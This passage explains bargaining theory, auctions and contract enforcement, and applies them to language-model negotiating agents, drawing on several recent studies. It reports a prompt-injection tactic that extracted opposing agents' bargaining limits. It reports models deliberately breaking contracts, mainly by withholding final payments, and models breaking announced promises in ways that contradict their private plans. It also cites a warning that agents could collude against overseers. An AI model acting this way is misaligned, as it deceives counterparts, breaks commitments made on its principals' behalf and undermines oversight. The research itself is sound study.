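If both agents have a discount factor d of 0.9, they agree at once, and the first proposer gets 52.6% and the other 47.4%. As d approaches 1, the division approaches the even split that Nash's rule recommends. If the agents differ in patience, the first proposer gets (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂), where d₁ is its own discount factor and d₂ is the other's. An agent with a factor of 0.4 bargaining with one with a factor of 0.9 gets only 16%, even if it proposes first.

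These answers assume that each agent knows the other's patience and can rely on the other to reason the same way. The answers are also sensitive to the rules. If both agents know that talks will end after ten rounds, whoever proposes in the tenth can demand everything. When d is 0.9, reasoning backwards from that round gives the first proposer 34% instead of 53%.

### What private information costs

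Now suppose only the seller knows the lowest price it would accept, and only the buyer knows the highest price it would pay. The seller has a reason to ask for more than its minimum, and the buyer to offer less than its maximum, so they may miss a deal that would benefit both.

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no set of rules can completely prevent this. As *Single-Sample Bilateral Trade with a Broker* (2026) states their theorem, no mechanism for trade between two parties can be at once incentive-compatible (neither side expects to gain by misreporting its value), individually rational (neither expects to lose by taking part), budget-balanced (nobody has to subsidise the trade) and efficient (the item changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does). The theorem applies when the two values are independent and their possible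 ranges overlap, so that a trade might or might not be worthwhile.

Dropping one requirement makes the others achievable. Suppose the buyer reports a value v and the seller reports a lower value c. The buyer could pay c while the seller receives v. Neither side's report affects its own price, so both can report honestly. But whoever runs the market must add v − c to every sale, which is the entire gain from the trade.

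A standard example measures the loss without a subsidy. The buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Both write down a price, and if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade halfway between the two. This game has many equilibria. In the one where each side's price is a linear function of its value,

buyer's bid = (2/3)v + 1/12,
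seller's asking price = (2/3)c + 1/4.

The bid reaches the asking price only if the buyer's value v exceeds the seller's value c by at least 1/4. If the seller's value is 0.4 and the buyer's is 0.6, both would gain from trading at 0.5, but the seller asks for 0.517 and the buyer bids 0.483, so they don't trade.

If the agents traded whenever v exceeded c, the average gain would be 1/6. In this equilibrium, the average gain is the integral of z(1 − z) from z = 1/4 to 1, where z = v − c. This equals 9/64, or about 84% of the possible gain. The agents miss 44% of the worthwhile trades, but only the least valuable ones. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no voluntary and unsubsidised mechanism does better on average in this case. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites their theorem as context for its finding that even the strongest language-model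 agents left some gains unrealised.

To calculate these bids, agents must know how each other's values are distributed and expect each other to follow the same equilibrium. Software that negotiates real contracts seldom has the information to do either.

### Making concessions by rule

Designers of automated negotiators have often given them a simple rule for the next offer instead. In 1998 Peyman Faratin, Carles Sierra and Nicholas Jennings introduced negotiation decision functions. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, describe these as adjustable concession strategies that turn the deadline and the other side's behaviour into the next offer. A common time-dependent rule for a seller is

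price at time t = target − (target − reserve) × (t/T)^(1/β),

where T is the deadline, the target is the opening price, and the reserve is the lowest price the seller will take. The parameter β controls when the seller concedes. A small β keeps the price high until shortly before the deadline, and a large β lowers it early. With a target of 100 and a reserve of 40, the prices are:

| Share of time used | Tough (β = 0.2) | Linear (β = 1) | Yielding (β = 5) |
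|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100 | 85 | 55 |
| 50% | 98 | 70 | 48 |
| 90% | 65 | 46 | 41 |
| 100% | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Suppose the buyer raises its offer steadily from 20 to a maximum of 80 over the same period. The yielding seller agrees to a price of about 48 just before half the time has passed. The linear seller gets 60 after two thirds of the time, and the tough seller gets about 72 after 86% of it. The tough seller does best here because the buyer follows its own schedule whatever the seller does, and because both have the same deadline. If the buyer had to leave after 80% of the seller's time, the tough seller would still be asking for just over the buyer's maximum of 80, and they would miss a deal that both wanted.

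Resource-dependent tactics base concessions on a limited resource other than time. A buyer might concede faster as the number of remaining sellers falls, or as its stock of a part runs low. Imitative tactics respond to the other side's concessions. If the buyer raises its offer by $6, for example, the seller lowers its price by $6. This keeps the seller from conceding to a buyer who doesn't. But two imitators that each wait for the other to concede first will never reach a deal, so designers usually combine imitation with a time-dependent rule.

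These tactics need only a few arithmetic operations per offer. The designer does the difficult reasoning, because they have to choose β and the mixture of tactics to suit the opponents the agent is likely to meet. In Russell and Subramanian's terms, the designer is choosing a program for an expected environment.

An agent can also learn about its opponent during the talks. Suppose a buyer that opened at 20 has reached only 22 by half time. It may be following the tough rule with a maximum of 80, in which case waiting will bring much better offers. But a linear buyer that can't pay more than 24 would also have reached 22. The agent can't tell from the offers so far which buyer it faces, though the two buyers call for opposite responses. Agents usually give each possible type of opponent a probability and update it after every offer. Short talks provide few offers to learn from, so the agent's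 initial beliefs then matter a great deal.

The possible types of agent are harder to list when the agents are built on language models. Shapira and colleagues point out that older methods assume the opponent comes from a known population. Their program learned from an agent's earlier games. It also had a small language model read the negotiation so far and answer what would happen next. The program discarded the answer and used the numbers the model had computed internally before it answered. With 16 earlier games from the same opponent, adding these numbers reduced the error in predicting its next bargaining offer by 14%.

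### Negotiating in words

A user can describe a bargaining strategy to a language-model agent in ordinary language, without choosing a concession formula. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues ran a competition to find out which instructions work. The 253 participants, from more than 50 countries, wrote prompts for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model. The agents conducted about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair or the terms of a tenancy or job offer. The tenancy and the job involved several issues, so an agent could gain by conceding on the ones that mattered less to it.

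Another language model rated how warm and how dominant each prompt was. Agents with warm prompts reached agreement more often, and in the negotiations with several issues they earned more points overall. But when they reached a deal, they got fewer points from it than colder agents. Dominant agents got more from each deal but reduced the total value the two sides created. Warmth therefore seems to help mainly by preventing breakdowns. However, the participants chose their own prompts, so warm prompts may have differed from cold ones in other ways. A different model might also respond differently to the same instructions.

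The prompt that secured the largest share for its own side used prompt injection, which means putting text into a message that the receiving model mistakes for instructions. It got opposing agents to reveal their bargaining limits, then pressed them whenever they offered less than the limit they had revealed. Models of bargaining with private information usually assume that an agent reveals its limit only if it chooses to, which may not be true of a language model. Opposing agents rated these negotiations among the least satisfactory in the competition. The best all-round prompt had its agent work out its priorities, its walk-away price and the other side's likely aims before negotiating, and included protection against prompt injection. This agent reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked near the top for both the value it created and the value it kept.

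Albayaydh and Zhao tested whether agents find trades that benefit both sides. In the basic version of their task, two agents divide 100 units each of A and B. The first values A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the second values them the other way around. Giving all of A to the first and all of B to the second gives each agent 200, which is also the Nash bargaining solution. Splitting both goods equally looks fair but gives each agent only 150, so together they get 75% of the possible total.

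Two models from Meta's Llama family played versions of this task 30 times under each of three conditions. In free conversation, their deals captured an average of about 75% and 76% of the possible total, little more than an even split would capture in the basic version. The second condition required offers in a fixed format, and the third added a program that checked each message against the protocol. Under both of these conditions, the models always reached agreement. The larger model's average rose to about 83%, but the smaller one's reached only 76% with the format alone and 78% with the checks. A clear protocol can ensure that agents understand what they have agreed to, but they still have to notice the better trade. Both models were much less capable than the leading ones, so stronger models may notice it more often.

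Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, compared nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba with an equilibrium calculated for the same game. A seller makes goods for $30 each, and a buyer resells them for $60. The buyer knows whether demand will be high or low, and the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. For up to ten rounds, they take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment. The prompts gave both agents the costs, the probabilities and each other's discount factors, so the experiment tested whether they could use this information, not whether they could discover it.

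In the main set of negotiations, 98.9% ended in agreement, and the agents captured 95.4% of the possible gains before any penalty for delay. The negotiations took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. Discounting for delay reduced the agents' gains to 66% of the possible total, while equilibrium play would have kept 96%. Liang and Xu treat the discounted figure as a stress test, because a round between programs takes seconds and a real firm might lose almost nothing by waiting for another round. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't explain the lost gains, since some trade is always worthwhile in this game.

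The weaker models made the more basic mistake of accepting contracts that would lose them money, although the prompt told them to reject such contracts. A seller that agrees to supply 50 units for $1,400, for example, loses $100. One side accepted a losing contract in 19.2% of negotiations between the least capable models, 0.6% of those in the middle group, and none of those between the most capable models. An ordinary program could check the arithmetic before an agent signs, which would take less computation and be more reliable than leaving the check to the agent.

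Capability had less effect on how the agents divided the gains. When copies of one model negotiated with each other, buyers got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The stated discount factors had a much larger effect, accounting for 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment's design produced. Rubinstein's model also predicts that the more patient side gets more, but in that model patience is a trait the bargainer actually has. The owner of a language-model agent can write any discount factor into the prompt. An impatient firm can therefore use a patient negotiator, so the other side has no reason to believe a stated discount factor it cannot check.

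### Agents with real owners

Firms already use such agents. Walmart, for example, negotiates some supplier contracts through software from Pactum. Public experiments on whole markets are more recent. One of the largest, Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), simulated a market in which some agents ordered meals or home repairs for invented customers and other agents sold them. Customers valued an order only if it met every requirement, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating.

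When the buying agents received the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. But longer lists of search results made customers worse off. In the restaurant market, going from 3 to 100 results reduced customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues describe this as satisficing and suspect that it partly explains the harm from longer lists. Simon's house seller might lose an offer by waiting, but these agents could probably have waited for a few more proposals without losing much. If real buying agents behave the same way, businesses will gain more from answering quickly than from improving what they sell.

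In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real goods on behalf of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then negotiated for them for a week without consulting them, each with a budget of $100. The employees carried out the deals from only one version of the market, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic ran three other versions for comparison, and in two of them it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

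Selling through Opus instead of Haiku raised the price of the same item by $2.68 on average, and buying through Opus lowered it by $2.45. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Yet the participants rated deals by the two models as equally fair. Of the 28 people who were represented once by each model in the mixed markets, 11 preferred the goods and prices that Haiku had obtained. A person who sees only the $38 price can't easily tell that a better negotiator would have sold the bicycle for $65.

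Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect once Anthropic controlled for the higher prices that aggressive sellers had initially asked for. The apparent conflict with Vaccaro and colleagues' results may be due to differences in preparation, since their participants had spent days testing and revising prompts, while Anthropic's employees gave their instructions in an interview of less than ten minutes. The employees were also trading with colleagues in a friendly setting, where hard bargaining may have had less effect.

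### Rules that make strategy unnecessary

A market designer can reduce the need for skilled negotiators by changing the rules. For example, three bidders might value an item at 40, 65 and 90. In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, the winner pays its own bid, so the bidder with a value of 90 wants to bid just enough to win. If it knows only that the others' values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, its equilibrium bid is two thirds of its value, or 60. That fraction depends on the number of bidders and the distribution of their values.

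In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, here 65. An agent's bid therefore affects whether it wins but not what it pays if it does. If the agent values the item at 90, bidding 75 would change the outcome only if the highest rival bid were between 75 and 90, and the agent would then miss a profitable purchase. Bidding 100 would change the outcome only if the highest rival bid were between 90 and 100, and the agent would then pay more than the item is worth to it. Bidding its true value is best whatever the others bid, so the agent doesn't need to predict their bids.

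Albayaydh and Zhao ran this auction 30 times with each of their two models. The larger model's winning bid was always exactly 90. The smaller model's ranged from 75 to 100, and only one was exactly 90. They conclude that the theoretical guarantee of honest bidding doesn't automatically carry over to language models. But the highest-value bidder still won every auction, and a winning bid that is 10 too high or too low leaves the price unchanged. Such errors would be costly against closer rivals, so a model that bids only roughly its value needs testing against them.

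The best bid in a second-price auction still takes some reasoning to find. In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li defined a stricter standard called obvious strategy-proofness. A strategy is obviously best if, at any point where an agent might first depart from it, the worst result of continuing is at least as good as the best result of departing. The sealed-bid version fails this test. If an agent values the item at 90 and bids 90, it may lose and gain nothing, while if it bids 75, it may win at a low price because the others bid low. To see that 90 is the better bid, the agent has to compare the two bids separately for each set of bids the others might make.

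An auction with a rising price passes the test. The price rises steadily, bidders drop out, and the last one left pays the price at which its final rival dropped out. Suppose the price has reached 70 and the item is worth 90 to the agent. Staying in until 90 brings a profit at best and nothing at worst, while dropping out always brings nothing. At each price, the agent only needs to check whether the item is worth more to it than that price.

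The same idea works for a single buyer and seller. In the earlier example with values between 0 and 1, suppose the rules fix the price at 0.5 and each side accepts or refuses. Nobody can gain by refusing a profitable trade or accepting a losing one. The sides trade a quarter of the time and gain 0.5 on average when they do, which captures 75% of the possible gains. The best equilibrium of the strategic game captures 84%, so making the agents' choices obvious loses only another nine percentage points. The price has to suit the market, though. A fixed price of 0.8 would capture just 48%.

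Not every collective decision allows such rules. As Albayaydh and Zhao note, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that when there are three or more alternatives, no reasonable rule short of dictatorship always makes honesty the best policy. Second-price auctions escape this because each bidder cares only about whether it gets the item and what it pays. These auctions also need an auctioneer that won't invent a high losing bid to push up the price. Bidders can cheat too, by lowering their bids late. To prevent this, Albayaydh and Zhao's protocol requires each bidder to commit cryptographically to its bid before revealing it.

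An agent can't learn what its owner wants from better rules, either. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each gave away a book and sent an agent to trade for another. After a chat of about five minutes, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented. An honest bid in a second-price auction wouldn't help someone whose agent had misjudged which book they wanted.

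## What makes an agent keep an agreement?

After two agents agree on a price, they still have to carry out the deal. Suppose a customer's agent orders a meal from a caterer's agent for $80. The meal is worth $100 to the customer and costs the caterer $60 to make, so each side gains $20 if both keep the agreement. If the caterer delivers first, the customer can pay and come out $20 ahead, or keep its money and come out $100 ahead. If nothing else depends on the choice, a self-interested maximiser doesn't pay. A caterer that foresees this refuses the order, and neither side gains anything. Payment in advance gives the caterer a reason to break the agreement instead, because once it has the $80 it saves $60 by not cooking.

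The customer is therefore worse off for being free to cheat. To get its meal, it needs either something that penalizes cheating or some way to convince the caterer that it won't cheat.

### Repetition, penalties and character

An agent that expects further deals with the same partner has something to lose, as players do in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, work out how much the future has to matter. Let R be an agent's payoff from a deal that both sides keep, T its payoff from breaking the deal while the other side complies, and P its payoff when neither side performs. Each later deal counts δ times as much as the one before. If a single breach ends all cooperation, keeping the agreement is best when

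δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For the customer, T is 100, R is 20 and P is 0, so δ must be at least 0.8. Paying half in advance and half on delivery makes cooperation easier. The customer can then save only $40 by cheating, and needs a δ of at least 2/3. The caterer could keep the $40 deposit without delivering, and needs a δ of at least 1/2.

Repeated dealing gives an agent a reason to keep an agreement only if the agents notice each breach, don't know which deal will be their last, and would actually stop trading with a cheat. With reputation, an agent that cheats can also lose trade with partners it has never met, provided they hear about the breach and recognise the agent. A program that can open a new account for free can avoid being recognised.

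A court or a trading platform can protect even a one-off deal, but it has to find out what happened. If it catches and fines non-payers only half the time, the fine has to be more than $160 to outweigh, on average, the $80 a customer saves by not paying.

The philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen looked for an answer in the agent's character. McClennen's resolute agent compares whole plans, adopts one and carries it out, like the lottery-ticket holder who stuck to her plan. Sajja and colleagues apply the idea to contracts. If the caterer can see the customer's plan before accepting the order, the customer gains $20 by planning to pay and nothing by planning not to, because the caterer would then refuse. The resolute customer therefore plans to pay, and still does so after the meal has arrived.

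This argument depends heavily on the caterer seeing the plan. If the caterer always recognises an honest customer but spots a cheat only with probability q, the cheat expects $100(1 − q), so honesty is the better plan only if q is above 0.8. The argument also does not rule out small breaches. A caterer that knows a customer will pay $65 instead of $80 still makes $5, so it accepts the order, and the customer gains $35 instead of $20. Sajja and colleagues acknowledge this gap and think repetition or other institutions may have to fill it.

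### Programs that read each other's code

A program can show others its plan by publishing its code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player gains by submitting a different one.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes Tennenholtz's example, CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, two CliqueBots get 3 each. If one player submits a different program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium in a single round, without future deals or fines.

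Reading each other's code doesn't determine which equilibrium the players choose. According to *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), program equilibria can support the same outcomes as repeated games, including mutual defection. CliqueBot is also brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two such programs would defect against each other if one were written in C++ and the other in Python.

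A more robust program, DupocBot, defects unless it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It never cooperates with a program that defects, as long as its proof system proves only true statements. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed that two copies cooperate if the maximum length is large enough, even though each seems to need a proof that the other has found a proof. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem. Roughly, if a system can prove "if this claim has a proof, then it is true", it can prove the claim itself. Here the claim is that both programs cooperate. A short enough proof of it would make it true, because both programs would find the proof and cooperate.

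Programs can also simulate each other instead of searching for proofs. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider simulation more practical. Simulation also treats two programs alike if they behave alike. Two programs that simulate each other could loop forever, but Oesterheld's earlier design avoids this by sometimes acting without simulating. However, simulation can't reach all of Tennenholtz's equilibria unless the programs share a source of random numbers.

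These methods have a mixed record in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which analysing code proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' programs. Language models may do better. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time with the class names hidden, and 84% with every name scrambled. But those strategies weren't written to mislead a reader. In a second experiment, agents wrote and revised programs after seeing each other's earlier code. Agents instructed to deceive tried feints but didn't score much better than their opponents.

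A language-model agent is harder to inspect than any of these programs. Its published code may do little more than send a prompt to a model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read as a plan. The partner also needs evidence that the published program is the one in use. Partial information may still help, since programs that had more information about each other could sustain more cooperation in Duclaux and colleagues' experiments. Duclaux and colleagues regard this as a danger where developers rely on AI agents to check one another, because agents that can trust each other can also collude against their overseers.

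### Negotiating a supply contract

Sajja and colleagues built ContractSim to test whether language models negotiate good contracts and then keep them. In its main setting, a customer with $200 orders pizza, pasta and soup from a caterer over eleven weeks. Six payment weeks alternate with five production weeks, in which the caterer buys ingredients and cooks. In the most uncertain versions, ingredient prices vary, up to half of an order may fail to arrive, and stock spoils. The agents can't renegotiate or talk after signing, and nobody gives refunds.

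The three models were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. Sajja and colleagues compared them with three benchmark players:

- The rational complier maximises its own utility among the policies that are likely to keep the contract. It solves max E[u] subject to P(contract kept) ≥ 0.95, assuming that the other side complies.
- The rational exploiter aims for the best response to a complier and ignores the contract. In practice, it never pays or never delivers.
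- The rational conditional complier behaves like the complier until it sees the other side break the contract, and then stops performing.

Three models negotiated in every combination, three times in each of six environments. Of these 162 negotiations, 159 ended in agreement. One of the models, Gemini 3.6 Flash, then translated the agreements into formal terms, and a manual check found no errors. But 15.1% of the agreements left at least one side worse off, on average, than no deal, and only 77.4% met the benchmark's standard of being at least 95% likely to succeed if both sides tried to keep them. The models also often accepted worse terms than they had already turned down. As suppliers, they did so in 14% to 32% of agreements, depending on the model.

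In the four environments with little or no uncertainty, all nine pairings produced deals that benefited both sides on average. In one highly uncertain environment, only three did. A simple program that lowered its demands by a concession formula found mutually beneficial contracts there without either side revealing its private information, so better deals were possible. But the comparison favors the program, because Sajja and colleagues ran it with many minimum demands and kept the best reliable contracts, while each pairing's result is an average of three negotiations.

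None of the models' contracts specified what should happen if a delivery fell short. When a prompt suggested adding such clauses, the models added them, but the clauses did little to make the contracts easier to keep.

### Keeping it

To test performance separately, Sajja and colleagues prepared 180 contracts and had each model carry them out as customer and as supplier against each benchmark player. The table shows the results against a conditional complier, which always carries out its side unless the model breaks the contract first. A customer's payoff is its remaining money plus the value of its food, and a supplier's is its profit.

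| Role | Player | Contracts it broke first | Average payoff | Share of breaches that were deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Claude Opus 5 | 27% | $347 | 90% |
| Customer | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | $356 | 96% |
| Customer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | $366 | 95% |
| Customer | Conditional complier | 0% | $344 | – |
| Supplier | Claude Opus 5 | 42% | $54 | 89% |
| Supplier | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16% | $41 | 28% |
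| Supplier | GPT-5.6 Sol | 29% | $55 | 50% |
| Supplier | Conditional complier | 3% | $49 | – |

GPT-5.6 Sol typically paid on time until it had all its food, then withheld the last payment. The conditional complier cannot respond, because it has nothing left to withhold. The customer is in the same position as a player in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppliers had a similar temptation earlier in the contract. One of the test contracts set payments of $180 in total, with $130 due by week 3, when the customer would have received only one of five deliveries. The ingredients for the other four would cost about $96 at average prices, even if none went missing, and the supplier had only $50 still to come, so it could save about $46 by stopping. Each delivery was worth $70 to the customer and cost only about $24 to make, so the two sides would not both have wanted to cancel. In one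 of its games, Claude Opus 5 delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its costs, and then decided to stop.

Sajja and colleagues found that the models kept breaking contracts even when the terms were easy to meet, and concluded that difficulty doesn't explain the breaches. That is clearly right for customers, who only have to send money, but less clear for suppliers. For the last column, another language model read the reasoning behind each breach, and it attributed about two thirds of Gemini's breaches as a supplier to bad planning. It had no usable reasoning for 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 162 breaches as a customer.

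The models mostly protected themselves against partners that cheated, and stopped keeping their side of the agreement in at least 89% of those games. As a supplier, though, Claude Opus 5 lost about $20 on average before it stopped supplying a customer that never paid.

### What the instructions asked for

The models had instructions to perform the contract, but their only stated priority was to maximise utility or profit. Breaking the contract had no consequences, and the prompts listed none. Under those instructions, keeping the last payment is the rational choice in economic theory, so the customers' breaches are no sign of poor reasoning. By the same standard, Claude Opus 5 made the odder choice by paying in full in nearly three quarters of its games. Against a supplier that complied unconditionally, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged $374, compared with $265 for the benchmark exploiter, which never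 paid and so left some suppliers without the money to cook.

The experiment does show that these models often don't treat a signed contract as a limit on an instruction to maximise. An employee told to make the highest possible profit will normally assume that the company still pays its bills, but an owner can't count on an agent to assume this.

Sajja and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt. In one version, they told the model to avoid being the first to break the contract and to plan ahead so that it would never have to. In another, they told it that it was in a repeated game and might lose future contracts. Additions like these reduced breach rates to between 2.8% and 13.1%. Customers' payoffs dropped towards the conditional complier's, mostly because they no longer profited from cheating. Suppliers earned much less than the conditional complier, perhaps because they bought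 extra ingredients to be safe.

Sajja and colleagues describe the second sentence as an institutional incentive and conclude that real incentives will be necessary. But the experiment contained no future contracts to lose, so it tested two kinds of instruction and not an institution. An instruction is also less reliable than a penalty because the owner writes the prompt and has a reason to leave the instruction out, since keeping the contract costs the owner money. The other side can't see the prompt, so it wouldn't know the instruction was missing.

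### Promises without a contract

Models break informal promises too. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) had models publicly announce a move before playing a one-round game, in scenarios chosen because they offered an opportunity to break a promise. On average, the models broke their word in 56.6% of these scenarios, mostly for their own benefit and usually without mentioning the broken promise in their reasoning.

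Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had each model write down a private plan before its announcement. In the games with the most deception, over 90% of the announcements that models broke had already contradicted their private plans. The two results are compatible, since a model may plan one move and announce another without ever describing this as a lie. They also found that the same model could be always honest in one game and almost never honest in another. Some models treated announcements as binding and others as empty talk, and this affected payoffs from the first round to the last.

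Agents also fail to handle agreements properly for reasons unrelated to self-interest. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies promises that an agent has no means of keeping, such as offering to follow up next week when it can't store a reminder. No penalty will make such an agent deliver. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested whether models know who can let them off a promise. Smaller models kept a promise even after the person they had made it to released them, while larger ones dropped a promise when anyone told them they could. Stating the rule about who can release a promise made the larger models less deferential, and a record of each promise's current status fixed errors that the rule alone didn't.

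### The limits of incentive engineering

*Endogenous games with goals* (2013) uses "incentive engineering" to mean that an outside authority taxes agents' actions to steer them towards a desirable outcome. It proposes that agents could instead pay one another to change their behaviour. This removes the authority, but unless the rules make promised payments binding, agents still have to keep their promises to pay.

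Castelfranchi and Conte doubted that incentives alone could hold a society of agents together. They compared agents that obey a norm because of its sanctions with agents that accept the norm as a reason in itself. When punishment is uncertain, they expected violations to spread easily among the first group, where compliance might collapse, and compliance to fluctuate or decline gradually among the second.

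The meal example shows how a collapse could happen. A $160 fine with a 50% chance of enforcement is just enough to make a maximiser pay its $80 bill. If the chance of enforcement falls to 40%, the expected fine is only $64, and every maximising customer stops paying at once. If the extra cases then overload the court, the chance falls further. A customer that accepts a duty to pay keeps paying when the chance of enforcement falls.

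There is also evidence that incentives can backfire in people by weakening their willingness to follow a norm. It is doubtful whether this applies to software, because fining a program doesn't change its motives unless someone retrains it on the results.

An economist would reply with Binmore's objection about saints, which still applies when agents have different designers. The objection is strong when partners can't tell a dutiful agent from a cheat. When they can, a designer has a selfish reason to build a trustworthy agent, because it gets contracts that a cheat doesn't. Relying on duty therefore still requires information, since partners have to detect dishonest agents beforehand, whereas a court has to detect breaches after the fact.

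### Rules, instructions or dispositions

A designer can treat an agreement as a hard limit or as one consideration among others. *Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation* takes the first approach, in which an agent maximises utility among the actions that norms permit. ContractSim's complier is close to this. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) takes the second, in which an agent adds the value of following or breaking norms to the value of its goals. An agent that values keeping its word at $50 will still keep the caterer's $80. But a caterer that treats the agreement as a hard limit might spend $500 on an emergency kitchen to deliver a meal worth $100. Castelfranchi himself wanted some flexibility. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes his and his colleagues' design for agents that recognise norms and sometimes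 deliberately violate them.

For payments, the safest choice is probably to take the decision away from the model. A third party could hold the last instalment and release it on delivery, which would have prevented GPT-5.6 Sol's usual breach regardless of its prompt. This works less well for food quality, because someone has to judge whether the caterer has delivered what it promised.

Instructions are the easiest option, and ContractSim suggests that a single sentence prevents most breaches. They suit an owner who wants to keep its agreements but worries that its agent won't, though they give little protection against an owner who doesn't want to keep them.

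That leaves training the model itself to be reluctant to break its word, whoever owns the agent. Since thousands of agents may run on the same model, partners could learn from experience how far to trust it. Greater ability probably won't produce this reluctance on its own. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* reports that, in a 2026 benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, stronger reasoners defected more readily in one-shot games. Today's models are also too inconsistent for a partner to trust an agent just from knowing which model it runs on. Sajja and colleagues turned the catering contract into one for hotel cleaning or AI hosting, changing only the labels and the scale of the prices. Claude Opus 5 broke the contract first in 32% of games as a caterer or its customer, 44% in hotel cleaning and 57% in AI hosting.
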